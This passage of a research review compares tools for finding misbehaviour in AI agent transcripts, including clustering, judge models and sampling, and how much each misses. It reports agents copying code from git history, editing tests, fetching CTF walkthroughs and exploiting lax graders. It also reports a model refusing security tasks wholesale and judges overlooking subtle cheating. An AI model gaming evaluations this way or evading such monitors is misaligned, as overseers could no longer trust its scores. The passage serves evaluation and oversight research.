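where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the points along the two axes and $n$ is the number of points. With 4,000 actions, $h$ is about a fifth of the smaller standard deviation. That is wide enough to blur a very small cluster into its surroundings. Zhong and colleagues report that prominent clusters stayed visible across reasonable widths, though they checked this only by eye.

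The density difference for group $g$ at a point $p$ on the map is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{g' \neq g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p),$$

where $\hat{f}_g(p)$ is the estimated density of group $g$ at that point, $K$ is the number of groups, and $g'$ stands for each of the other groups in turn. In words, it is the density of one group minus the average density of the others.

Suppose four models worked on the same benchmark, and the history lookups lie in one corner of the map. If the first model has a density of 0.08 there and the others have 0.01, 0 and 0.02, the difference for the first model is 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07. Hodoscope colours regions red where the difference is positive and blue where it is negative. A reviewer clicks on points in a red region to read the summaries and the original tool calls.

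If all four models looked up the history equally often, the difference would be about zero and the corner would have no colour, however many lookups it contained. The colours therefore depend heavily on how the transcripts are grouped. By default they are grouped by the model that produced them, but a user can group them by any recorded attribute.

Strictly speaking, Hodoscope doesn't assign actions to clusters, and it doesn't outline or name the red regions. The reviewer decides whether the actions in a red region have something in common, and whether that is misbehaviour or only a different way of working.

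Zhong and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN, a conventional clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and can leave out isolated points. They fitted it to the comparison groups' actions and looked for actions by the target group that fell outside the resulting clusters. This method treats one-off and repeated unusual actions alike, since both fall outside the clusters. The density difference, by contrast, is high only where the target group has many actions and the comparison groups have few.

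### Which action to read next

Some reviewers will want a reading list instead of a map. Hodoscope can rank up to 500 actions per group. It begins with the action that has the highest density weight, and then repeatedly picks the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(i) = w\big(\Delta_g(x_i)\big) \cdot \min_{j \in S} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert.$$

Here $i$ is an action by group $g$ that is not yet on the list, $x_i$ is its position on the map, and $S$ is the set of actions already chosen. The last factor is the distance from $i$ to the nearest action in $S$, after Hodoscope rescales the two axes to have the same spread. The function $w$ converts the density difference into a weight, which is between 0.1 and 1 for positive differences and between 0 and 0.1 for negative ones.

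Suppose the list starts with a history lookup. A second history lookup has a weight of 0.9 but is only 0.1 away from the first, so it scores 0.09. An action that alters a test has a weight of 0.4 and is 1.5 away, so it scores 0.6. An ordinary file read has a weight of 0.05 and is 3 units away, so it scores 0.15. The altered test has the highest score, so it comes next. The reviewer therefore sees one example of a pattern before moving on to a different one. This helps the reviewer find more kinds of behaviour, but the list can't be used to count instances of any one kind.

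### AutoTraceGT: categories without embeddings

In AutoTraceGT, language models form the categories by reading and comparing text, rather than by using distances between embeddings. Lu and colleagues took the models' roles from the stages of grounded theory.

In open coding, a model reads one transcript in chunks of 50 messages and carries notes from each chunk to the next. It labels what the agent does with codes of two to five words, such as "diagnose environment constraints". For each code, it lists the steps covered and gives a short quotation as evidence. The model decides how many codes a transcript needs.

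In axial coding, a model groups the codes from a batch of 30 transcripts into categories and describes how the categories relate to each other. Each category has a definition, a list of the codes that support it, and a tag that shows whether those codes came from successful runs, failed runs or both.

A third role, the codebook manager, compares the new categories with the existing codebook, the list of all categories so far. It can add a new category, merge it into an existing one, split a category, or flag a problem. Lu and colleagues instruct it to merge whenever it finds a compatible category. The manager records each decision with a reason, so a user can trace a category back to the transcripts behind it.

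One such record concerns SWE-agent, a system that fixes bugs in software projects. The manager's first codebook had a category called "edit application errors", with 9 supporting members, which covered edits that the system rejected or that immediately broke the code. Over the next nine versions, the manager merged ten other proposals into it, including "misapplied edits" and "syntax-breaking edits", and the category grew to 84 members. It then included both edits to the wrong file and edits with faulty syntax, so an analyst who wanted to tell them apart would have to go back to the individual codes.

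After the last batch, another model picks a core category and explains how the other categories relate to it. For GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, it chose "persistent repetition without adaptation". This model works from the codebook and the manager's log, not the transcripts.

### When to stop reading

Grounded theorists stop collecting data at saturation, the point where new material no longer leads to new categories. AutoTraceGT turns this into a numerical rule. Let

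$$r_t = \frac{\text{additions to the codebook in round } t}{\text{all the manager's decisions in round } t}.$$

The software stops after the first round in which both $r_t$ and $r_{t-1}$ are below a threshold $\epsilon$, which Lu and colleagues set at 0.2. (Their formal definition uses the number of additions, but in their experiments they applied the threshold to this rate.)

If the manager makes 12 decisions in one round and 2 of them are additions, the rate is about 0.17. If it makes 10 in the next round and 1 is an addition, the rate is 0.1 and the run ends, even though the latest batch produced a new category. In 12 runs on SWE-agent, the median rate in the final round was 0.056 and the highest was 0.167. A stricter threshold of 0.1 required an average of seven more batches with one of the models, GPT-4.1-mini.

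To test whether the instruction to merge caused the low rate, Lu and colleagues reran the later stages on SWE-agent with a prompt that treated adding and merging equally. The average rate barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.129, and the run still met the stopping rule. But the final codebook had 26 categories instead of 20, so the instruction affects how finely the software divides behaviour.

Reaching saturation is also only weak evidence that rare behaviour has been found. With GPT-5-mini, completing a codebook took three to six batches, or 90 to 180 transcripts out of collections of about 2,000. If 0.5% of transcripts contain a history copy, even 180 randomly chosen transcripts have about a 41% chance of including none, in which case the software would stop before the models had read an example. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule isn't identical to saturation in sociology, and they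 suggest that future versions also use the number of examples in each category.

### How the three designs differ

| | Clio | Hodoscope | AutoTraceGT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit grouped | A summary of one conversation | A summary of one action | Short codes, several per transcript |
| Source of the categories | k-means forms the groups and a model names them | A reviewer interprets dense regions on a map | Models group the codes and revise a codebook |
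| Stopping point | Every conversation has a cluster and the hierarchy has enough levels | The reviewer stops reading | Two consecutive rounds with few additions |

The unit determines what has to happen for a history lookup to become visible. In Clio, the one- or two-sentence summary has to mention the lookup. In Hodoscope, the lookup always gets its own point, but the summarising model doesn't receive the bug report, so the reviewer has to compare the dates in the transcript. AutoTraceGT's open-coding model has more context because it reads 50 messages at a time, but it still has to assign the lookup a code, and later stages can merge that code into a category such as "investigates the codebase".

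Clio and Hodoscope process every transcript the user gives them before showing any results. AutoTraceGT reads transcripts in batches. After each batch, it updates its categories and either continues or stops, so it may leave most of the corpus unread. A judge can then apply the codebook to the remaining transcripts.

### Hierarchical summarisation

Some harmful behaviour isn't visible in any single action or conversation. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic dealt with this when it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer. The method summarises the records in two stages instead of clustering them.

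First, a model summarises each interaction, meaning one prompt and Claude's response. The prompt can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, which the model reduces to a summary of a few hundred tokens covering what the user intended and any real-world effects. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries in one prompt and writes a report on the overall pattern of use, typically for a single user. If the summaries show a thousand clicks on the same advertisement, each harmless on its own, the model can report a probable click farm.

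Anthropic uses both Clio and hierarchical summarisation. Clio can put similar requests from many accounts into one cluster. Hierarchical summarisation groups interactions by account, so its groups are fixed in advance, and it examines each account in more depth.

The method also has elements of hypothesis-driven search. The prompt describes several tiers of harm with examples, and the model assigns a tier to what it finds, so staff know what to review first. The model also has instructions to flag clearly harmful use that the prompt doesn't list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives this way. This instruction resembles the "other" category in CAISI's rubrics and has the same limitation.

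The second stage depends entirely on the first, so Anthropic's staff compared a sample of interaction summaries with the original records. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. The reports on whole accounts are harder to grade because they contain more inference. Each report cites representative interactions. When a reviewer agrees that a report points to a violation, they read these interactions and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The random sample is a useful check because the model chose the citations to support its own conclusion.

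## What has each strategy found in practice?

Hodoscope's main discovery concerns Commit0, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can write the code missing from a real software library. The benchmark's designers removed much of each library's code from the current files but left the older versions in the git history, so an agent could look up the original and copy it.

Zhong and colleagues compared the runs of 15 models on this benchmark. On the map for MiniMax-M2.5, one region of git-history operations stood out. They opened some of these actions and saw the agent browse the history, find the versions that contained the original code and copy it. After they reported the flaw, the maintainers collapsed the history into a single version. In new runs, M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and MiniMax-M2.1, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner and Kimi-K2-Thinking each lost about 12.5 points.

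Closing the loophole and rerunning the test provides strong confirmation, although the scores are coarse. All ten scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to three, and the other models each solved two fewer. One model might drop two tasks by bad luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a drop in all five. M2.5's running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds after the fix, as one would expect if it now had to write the code.

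SWE-bench users had already reported that models could exploit the git history. The researchers discovered that Commit0 had the same flaw, which anyone who thought to search the transcripts for `git log` could have found. The behaviour wasn't rare. A simple rule that matches such commands counted 163 of M2.5's 940 actions (17%) as exploiting the history, so ten actions drawn at random would have had about an 85% chance of including one.

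### Two known exploits, found again

Zhong and colleagues also tried Hodoscope on two sets of transcripts with known problems. One set came from iQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose first SWE-bench evaluation used outdated environments where the git history still contained the later fixes. They compared iQuest-Coder-V1's 4,006 actions with 7,853 by o3, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek, and the git history lookups again formed a visible region.

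They describe this rediscovery as blind, but the problem had been public since January 2026, they did the reviewing themselves, and they don't explain how they kept that knowledge from influencing what they clicked on. The result shows that the map can make visible a pattern that accounts for only 2% of a model's actions. It is weaker evidence that a reviewer who had never heard of the exploit would have recognised it.

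The other set came from ImpossibleBench, a collection of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5's runs on ordinary SWE-bench tasks were compared with its runs on the impossible versions. The map separated several kinds of cheating. In SymPy, for example, an agent changed the last number in a test's expected answer from 3 to 4. In Django, a test expected an odd result when a function received the same input again, so an agent made the program remember the earlier call.

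Cheating was easy to confirm because these tasks can't be solved honestly, so any edit to a test file is cheating. A rule that matched only such edits flagged 297 of 26,375 actions. But Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew the transcripts contained cheating and had already studied its forms. They had also chosen two groups of transcripts in which cheating was the most likely difference. A developer with ordinary logs may not have two such groups to compare.

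### Clio and the networks of accounts

Clio's published safety discoveries concern what users did with Claude. Tamkin and colleagues report three networks of accounts that broke Anthropic's rules.

In one case, Clio produced a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic and from many different accounts. Asking for keywords is normal marketing work and no single conversation broke the rules, so a judge reading one transcript at a time would have had no reason to flag any of them. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were acting together and removed them.

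Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same complicated prompt structure. Anthropic prohibits such content, so a judge could have caught these conversations individually. But the company doesn't usually remove an account for one violation, and it removed these because they were coordinated. The third network was found through heavy traffic from several accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues don't say whether any single conversation would have revealed the reselling.

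Anthropic's policies already covered all three kinds of abuse, but staff didn't know that these networks existed or what they were asking Claude to do. Several of the networks used formats that simple text matching would have missed. Authorised employees confirmed each case by reading conversations and examining the accounts. Outsiders can't repeat that check, and Anthropic hasn't published the number of accounts or conversations involved.

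Before the 2024 US elections, staff used Clio to look for harms they hadn't foreseen. Some clusters led them to remove accounts, but most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which the rules already prohibited.

### What CAISI's judges caught

CAISI, the US centre, knew much more about what it might find. According to CAISI's *Background*, METR had seen models modify tests and scoring code, and SWE-bench users had reported the git-history lookups. Scale AI, which also evaluates models, had found models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

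CAISI wrote known risks like these into its rubrics, and its judges could add an "unintended solution" flag if the cheating had directly produced a successful result. This separated agents that profited from cheating from agents that merely tried. CAISI reported the following successful cases after human review, and NIST gives the share of transcripts affected as a lower bound:

| Benchmark | How agents succeeded | Models | Share of transcripts |
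|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | o3 (2) | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks or wrote code to suit the tests | o4-mini (5) | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Produced the required effect without the intended attack | GPT-4o, o1, o3, o4-mini, Opus 4 | 4.8% |

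Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions, and many of the challenges have solutions online. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the letters the flag had to start with, and submitted the match.

In CVE-Bench, agents must attack a server through a particular known vulnerability. One task required a specially formed request that would trap the server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent a stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The grading program checked only whether the server was down, so the agent passed. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the problem lay more in the tasks than in any one model.

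Two of CAISI's searches began as narrow queries, one for code written to suit the tests and one for lookups in the git history, because other people had reported both. Only the search for such code found successful cheating. CAISI doesn't say which instruction caught the attacks on CVE-Bench. Its broad instruction to flag every success that differed from the intended solution would have been enough, since those attacks sent a flood of random data, which looks nothing like the reference attack. If that instruction did catch them, a broad query found the most common form of successful cheating in the review.

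Failed attempts were far more widespread. All 14 models in the Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests, but this didn't help because the grading system restores the original files.

CAISI realised during the review that its Cybench prompt had never told agents not to look up flags or walkthroughs, so some of these cases broke no stated rule. It counted them as cheating anyway, because it defines cheating by whether the result still measures what the evaluator intended. It has since rewritten the rules in several prompts and decided to run its coding evaluations offline.

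### Docent's broad questions

On InterCode, a broad question had revealed that the environment was missing software. In its short announcement, Transluce credits only the added packages for GPT-4o's rise from 68.6% to 78%. But Meng and colleagues also switched on internet access in the same update, and at least one task required the agent to download a program. The new runs confirm that the environment had been lowering GPT-4o's score, but it's unclear from them how much of the gain came from the packages.

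Eleven of the 79 tasks still had no successful run in five attempts. The researchers checked these by hand and found that four were broken. One was to identify the owner of an internet address, but the owner had changed since the task was written. Most of the other seven became solvable with a hint or a small correction, such as a reminder to look inside a file named "hidden".

The researchers used another broad query to look for cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved a Cybench task through an unintended shortcut. Docent returned a run in which the agent was supposed to attack a blogging service to obtain the flag. Instead, the agent read the flag in a configuration file that the designers had left exposed by mistake. To test whether the leak explained the success, the researchers removed the flag from the tool's output and let the agent continue. It failed in all ten attempts. This confirms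 the explanation better than a reviewer's opinion would, because it shows what the agent did without the shortcut.

Meng and colleagues also wondered whether GPT-4o got distracted when it failed, so they asked Docent whether the agent had ever done anything completely irrelevant to the task. Docent found ten examples in which the agent got stuck and began to write gibberish. In one, it mentioned "chestnut facts" in the middle of a security challenge. The researchers' question didn't mention gibberish, and they didn't need to define it because it is obviously out of place.

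A narrow query can also lead to a surprise if somebody reads the results. The researchers searched transcripts from AgentHarm, which tests whether agents help with harmful requests, for attempts to open files that didn't exist. In one transcript, the error message included the folder name "harmful_tools", and after seeing it Claude refused to plagiarise a short story. When the researchers removed the telltale words from the path, Claude no longer refused, which showed that the path had been revealing the test's purpose.

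Docent also writes automatic summaries that point out mistakes and other interesting moments in each transcript. But each of these findings came after a person asked a question, and Meng and colleagues don't credit any of them to the summaries.

### Leaked answers on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used Docent on a much larger project. They ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks and analysed 2,184 transcripts from four of those benchmarks. For each benchmark, they started with simple questions in six categories: broken instructions, tool failures, recovery from errors, checking of results, obstacles in the environment, and shortcuts or cheating. They then refined the questions into rubrics, often as complete decision trees.

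Most of these rubrics were narrow. One for TAU-bench, a simulated airline help desk, checked whether the agent's last action used the right tool but with a wrong detail. The analysis found bookings charged to the wrong card. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 spent $2,010 for a customer with a $1,000 budget and also used the wrong payment method. An ordinary score would count this as a failed task, the same as if the agent had declined to book anything.

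The cheating rubrics were broader. On AssistantBench, which sets research tasks on the web, the team found eight cases in which an agent came across the official answer online, though not all of them were successful cheats. In one published example, GPT-4.1 saw the answer in the summary of a research paper, decided not to use it and carried on with the task.

The most consequential finding was a leak in the official TAU-bench code, which includes an agent with worked examples in its prompt. The Docent analysis revealed that some of these examples were tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on the affected runs and had to exclude the scores. They don't say which question exposed the leak. Their cheating rubric for TAU-bench mentions leaked answers, but they revised their rubrics as they went, so it's unclear whether that wording came before the discovery.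 The leak is easy to verify by comparing the examples with the test.

The published examples of wrong bookings came from this agent. They show that such errors happen, but not how often an agent without the leaked examples would make them. The researchers also checked samples of flagged transcripts by hand for three of the rubrics, none of which was about cheating.

### Refusals in 6,390 security transcripts

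UK AISI started its review of capture-the-flag transcripts without a query. Nine unnamed models had each attempted 71 tasks ten times. Staff read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks and wrote down whatever looked odd. They noticed that some models refused outright, while others gave up and wrote long farewells, one of which began "My dearest friend".

The team then measured simple features of all the transcripts, such as their length. About 30% of the transcripts from a model labelled B4 were around 800 messages long. Staff found that 95% of the model's messages in these transcripts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered these refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. It had therefore never engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, and the institute couldn't use those attempts to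 judge its ability.

A keyword search confirmed the pattern, finding a standard refusal phrase in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from another model, B5. To find less uniform behaviour, such as giving up halfway, the team had a language model label individual messages in a subset of the transcripts, but accepted the labels without validating them.

The discovery came from reading transcripts and charting their lengths, and search was then used to measure it. Like clustering, the chart showed an unusual group before anyone had defined what was wrong with it, but it required only a message count, with no embeddings or summaries.

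### What the success stories leave out

All these cases were reported by people who had found something. If a team clustered 50 collections of transcripts, found an exploit in three and published only those three, readers would see a perfect record. Anthropic doesn't say how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, or how many safety runs found nothing. All three of Zhong and colleagues' case studies contain an exploit. Meng and colleagues chose their examples to introduce a new tool.

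CAISI comes closest to supplying the missing denominator, because it reports how many tasks and models it covered and includes searches that found nothing. Those null results apply only to the behaviours in its rubrics, so they don't show how many other kinds of cheating went unnoticed.

Comparing the two strategies is even harder because their successes mostly come from different transcripts. CAISI and the Hodoscope team (Zhong and colleagues) both studied SWE-bench Verified or its parent benchmark, but CAISI searched its own old logs, while the Hodoscope team used iQuest's runs in environments with a known leak. History copying was common in one collection and apparently absent as a successful strategy in the other. That difference comes from the models and their environments, and would exist whichever tool was used.

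Zhong and colleagues also ran judges on ImpossibleBench, but to test whether examples from Hodoscope improved the judges. They don't report running judges on the Commit0 transcripts. A narrow query about version history would probably have found the copying there, since the trick was already known from SWE-bench. It is unclear whether a judge told only to look for cheating would have found it. Claude Opus 4.6 judged a single history lookup acceptable, but the whole Commit0 transcript would also have shown a judge the instruction to rewrite the missing code and the agent copying it back.

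## How much does each strategy miss?

A hypothesis-driven search misses a behaviour entirely if nobody asks about it. It also misses individual cases when the judge answers no for a transcript that shows the behaviour. A better judge overlooks fewer cases, but even a perfect one would find none of the 50 history copies in the invented corpus if its rubric covered only altered tests.

### Can a broad question cover the rest?

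An evaluator could instead ask for anything suspicious. Zhong and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by giving it the exact text of one `git log` action from a run by iQuest-Coder-V1 and asking whether the behaviour was suspicious or problematic. The model considered the history lookup routine until they added a report explaining that some agents use `git log` to copy the fix.

This was one action from one run, so it doesn't show how often a judge would make the mistake. The model also didn't see the rest of the run, as a judge normally would. Programmers use `git log` constantly, and "routine" is a fair description of the command by itself. Zhong and colleagues don't report showing the model an innocent lookup with the same exploit report, so the report may have helped the model recognise cheating or just made it suspicious of `git log`.

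They suggest that Opus 4.6 missed the exploit because its training data contained few accounts of it. Newer models' training data may well include more, but that wouldn't help them spot an exploit nobody has written about yet.

### Cases the judge overlooks

Judges also overlook cheating when their task is to find it. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this on 517 artificial coding transcripts, 268 with cheating and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, with instructions to keep the cheating subtle, and three software engineers checked them.

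When the models judged one transcript at a time, GPT-5.2 did best, with a "detection rate" of 45%. This is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for spotting cheating transcripts and for spotting honest ones, rather than the share of cheating that the model found. A judge that called all 517 transcripts honest would score about 33%, so 45% is a poor result.

Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest transcript, but its recall was extremely low, even though it had written the transcripts itself. Someone who checked only the transcripts it flagged would have found no mistakes.

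Deshpande and colleagues read 34 answers from each judge model to find out what went wrong. The judges often let cheating pass because the user in the transcript had accepted the work. They were also lenient towards agents that openly described their shortcuts. In other cases they noticed the shortcut but attributed it to poor engineering, and a more pointed prompt didn't change this. An evaluator could at least state in the rubric that a user's approval doesn't rule out cheating.

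Adding more judge models helps less when they make the same errors. The three best models gave the same answer 90.9% of the time, about as often as a single model gave the same answer across three runs (90.1%). Their scores were far below 90%, so they must have shared many errors. CAISI's use of three models therefore protects less against missed cases than three independent readers would.

Letting GPT-5.2 compare transcripts in groups of up to ten helped more. Its score rose to 63%, apparently because the honest transcripts showed it what normal work looked like. The method is hard to apply to long runs because ten transcripts from the invented corpus would total 500,000 tokens, and several of the models tested could take only 200,000.

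Recall also depends heavily on which model is the judge. Zhong and colleagues had several models judge transcripts from ImpossibleBench, using a prompt that defined any change to the tests as cheating. They set each judge's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the honest runs. At those thresholds, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of the cheating runs, GPT-4.1 caught 36%, and GPT-4o-mini caught none.

Some of the evidence is missing from transcripts. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) built software that records what happens on the machine running a benchmark, including how the score is produced. It was 96% accurate at distinguishing runs that had exploited a loophole from runs that only had one available, compared with 36% for a detector that used only transcripts.

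One of their agents had to write a program that moves a simulated two-legged robot. The program included a function that made the robot almost weightless, so that nearly any movement would pass the test. The agent only wrote files during its run, and the function took effect later, when the scoring software ran the program. A judge could have caught the trick by reading the code closely, but on a map of actions it would look like any other file edit.

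### Why rare behaviour disappears in clusters

Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, "such as a single example of extreme misuse", and that it can't prove a behaviour is absent. Anthropic's safety staff switch off the minimum cluster sizes, but that doesn't solve the problem, because a rare case usually ends up inside a large cluster of ordinary ones.

Suppose Clio sorts the invented corpus into 100 clusters by the task requested. Each of the 50 history copies goes into the cluster for its task, such as date-formatting bugs or database errors, so the clusters average half a case each. If the cases are spread at random, about 60 clusters contain none, 30 contain one, and 10 contain two or more.

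A cluster with one case also contains about 99 ordinary transcripts. Clio's naming model is given a random 50 of the 100 summaries, so there is an even chance that the case is left out. Even if the case is included, the model has to name what the 50 summaries have in common, and the name will be something like "fix date-formatting bugs".

Grouping by action works much better here. The 50 lookups have nearly the same summary whatever the agent was fixing, so they can form one visible cluster, and a reviewer can find the behaviour by opening a few of its points.

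Even then, the lookups may be too few to notice. If each of the 10,000 runs has 50 actions, the corpus has 500,000 actions, and 50 lookups are 0.01% of them. The rarest behaviour in the Hodoscope team's ranking tests made up 1.1% of the actions in its group. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour found in very few runs may not form a visible cluster, but their tests don't show how rare a behaviour can be and still form one.

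Hodoscope can miss very common behaviour too, because it highlights only differences between groups. Its developers concede that it loses much of its advantage over random sampling when all groups misbehave equally often. A judge with the right rubric doesn't have this problem, because it assesses each transcript separately. An evaluator using Hodoscope could create a difference by adding a group that has no opportunity to cheat, such as runs in environments without the later history.

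### How soon does a reviewer reach the first case?

Zhong and colleagues measured how far down Hodoscope's reading list a reviewer has to go to reach the first confirmed case. They used the three collections from their case studies and repeated each test ten times, with a random half of the actions and a new map each time. Under a fixed rule, a case was a command that exploits the git history in Commit0 and iQuest-Coder-V1, or an edit to a test file in ImpossibleBench.

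The table gives the average position of the first case. The lower rows show the results with part of the system removed or replaced.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest-Coder-V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope with no density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
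| Hodoscope with older, weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A reviewer who reads actions in random order finds the first case about as quickly as the prevalence predicts. In Commit0, 17.3% of the target model's actions exploited the history, so a reviewer can expect to find one among the first six. Hodoscope reduced the number of actions to review by only five there, but by 87 on ImpossibleBench, where 1.1% of actions were cases of the behaviour being sought.

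HDBSCAN, the conventional clustering algorithm, did worse than Hodoscope on all three collections and worse than random order on iQuest-Coder-V1. The researchers had even given it a considerable advantage by using the correct answers to choose its best cluster size for each collection. It did poorly partly because it treats one-off oddities and repeated patterns alike.

When Hodoscope embedded the raw text of each action instead of a summary, it did no better than chance on iQuest-Coder-V1, probably because actions grouped by project and tool rather than by purpose. The quality of the summarising model mattered much less. GPT-4o-mini and an older embedding model produced nearly the same positions as the default models.

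Comparing groups, Hodoscope's central idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two collections, the history lookups were dense enough within the target model's own actions to reach the top of the list without any comparison. Even on ImpossibleBench, results varied widely between repeats, with an average of 62 and a standard deviation of 72.

These positions measure review effort, not recall. A reviewer who finds a case at position 3 knows the exploit exists and can stop reading, however many cases remain. The first 20 actions on Hodoscope's lists contained an average of 5.6 cases for Commit0, 1.2 for ImpossibleBench and 1.3 for iQuest-Coder-V1, or about 1% to 7% of the cases in each half-sample. The share is low by design because the lists favour variety.

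The positions also don't measure whether Hodoscope found other kinds of misbehaviour. If a collection contained five exploits and Hodoscope ranked one of them first, the reported position would be 1 even if the other four never appeared on the list.

The test was easier than real use in two respects. Zhong and colleagues ranked actions from the group they already knew contained the exploit, whereas someone new to Commit0 would have had 15 models to choose from. They also used a rule to recognise the cases, whereas a human reviewer might read a `git log` command at position 1 and consider it routine, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

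### How many kinds of failure does AutoTraceGT find?

Lu and colleagues tested more directly what share of failure types AutoTraceGT finds, by comparing its categories with lists that human experts had compiled. They ran it on failed runs from three benchmarks: 100 from ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), 50 from GAIA, and 50 from WebShop (a simulated online shop). GPT-5 then decided which of its categories matched the experts'. For comparison, they also gave GPT-5-mini, the model AutoTraceGT used in this test, as many transcripts as would fit into one prompt and had it write categories in a single pass.

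| Benchmark | Experts' types covered | Individual explanations covered | Types covered in one pass | Explanations covered in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 75.0% | 82.4% | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| GAIA | 73.7% | 58.0% | 54.5% | 46.0% |
| WebShop | 90.9% | 87.9% | 63.6% | 78.8% |

The experts also explained what went wrong in each run, and the table shows how many of these explanations fitted at least one of the software's categories. A codebook can cover most of the experts' types and still miss what went wrong in many runs. The most worrying result is on GAIA, where AutoTraceGT covered nearly three quarters of the types but 42% of the explanations fitted none of its categories.

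Reading in batches and revising the categories added 15 to 27 percentage points to the coverage of types. The exact percentages are hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues list 15, 11 and 10 expert types for the three benchmarks, and AutoTraceGT's 75.0%, 73.7% and 90.9% don't correspond to whole numbers of types out of those totals.

GPT-5's matching seems slightly strict. Two graduate students checked 100 pairs of descriptions and agreed with each other on 87. Of those 87, they overturned seven of GPT-5's "no match" decisions and one of its matches, so the true coverage may be a little higher.

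The experts' lists had gaps as well. AutoTraceGT produced 17 categories that matched nothing on them. Both students considered all 17 to be real behaviours and agreed that 14 were kinds of failure.

None of this tests rare misbehaviour. A behaviour that occurs in 0.5% of runs would most likely be absent from a collection of 50 or 100 runs. Lu and colleagues also warn that the categories can inherit the blind spots of the model that writes them, and that several models may share them. For example, a model that treats looking up history as normal will probably label it as routine.

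### Putting a limit on the missed cases

For a behaviour that somebody has defined, an evaluator can at least put an upper bound on how many cases the judge may have missed. Suppose the judge flags 244 of the 10,000 transcripts for history copying, and people confirm 45 of those 244. The evaluator then reads a random 300 of the 9,756 unflagged transcripts, which takes about 750 hours, and finds no cases.

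This doesn't mean there are none. If 1% of the unflagged transcripts were cases, the chance of drawing 300 without meeting one would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

A share above 1% would make the empty sample less likely still, so the evaluator can rule out higher shares with about 95% confidence. (Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.) But 1% of 9,756 is about 98 missed cases, which gives

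$$\text{recall} \geq \frac{45}{45 + 97.6} \approx 0.32.$$

The true recall is 90%, because the judge found 45 of the 50 cases in the corpus. After 750 hours of reading without finding a missed case, the evaluator can claim only that recall is probably at least 32%. Finding one missed case in the sample would have reduced that lower limit to about 23%.

To show that recall is at least 80%, reviewers would have to read more than 2,000 unflagged transcripts and find no cases. With five cases still hidden among those transcripts, they would probably find one.

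An evaluator can save work by sampling where missed cases are most likely, for example among unflagged transcripts that contain `git log` or `git show`. Any cases found there are ones the judge missed. But if the sample contains none, the judge may still have missed agents that downloaded newer code from GitHub, since their transcripts may not be in the sample. A recall estimate based on this sample would cover only part of the corpus and would probably be too high.

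The sample of 300 transcripts doesn't give an upper bound on how many kinds of behaviour were missed, because its readers may overlook an exploit they have never heard of.

### The lawyers who thought they had found 75%

The best-known study of this problem, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), tested STAIRS, an IBM program that finds documents containing chosen words, with lawyers as the searchers. The collection held almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence in a large lawsuit. Blair (1996) later explained in *STAIRS Redux* that the case concerned the construction of BART, the San Francisco area's rapid transit system.

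Two of the defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into searches. The lawyers insisted on finding at least 75% of the relevant documents. They read the results of each search and could ask for revisions as often as they wanted. A search ended only when the lawyer confirmed in writing that it had met the 75% target.

Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have needed to be impractically large. They sampled parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results. Across the 40 requests Blair and Maron measured, average recall was 20%. This was a maximum, because they didn't estimate how many relevant documents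 were elsewhere in the collection.

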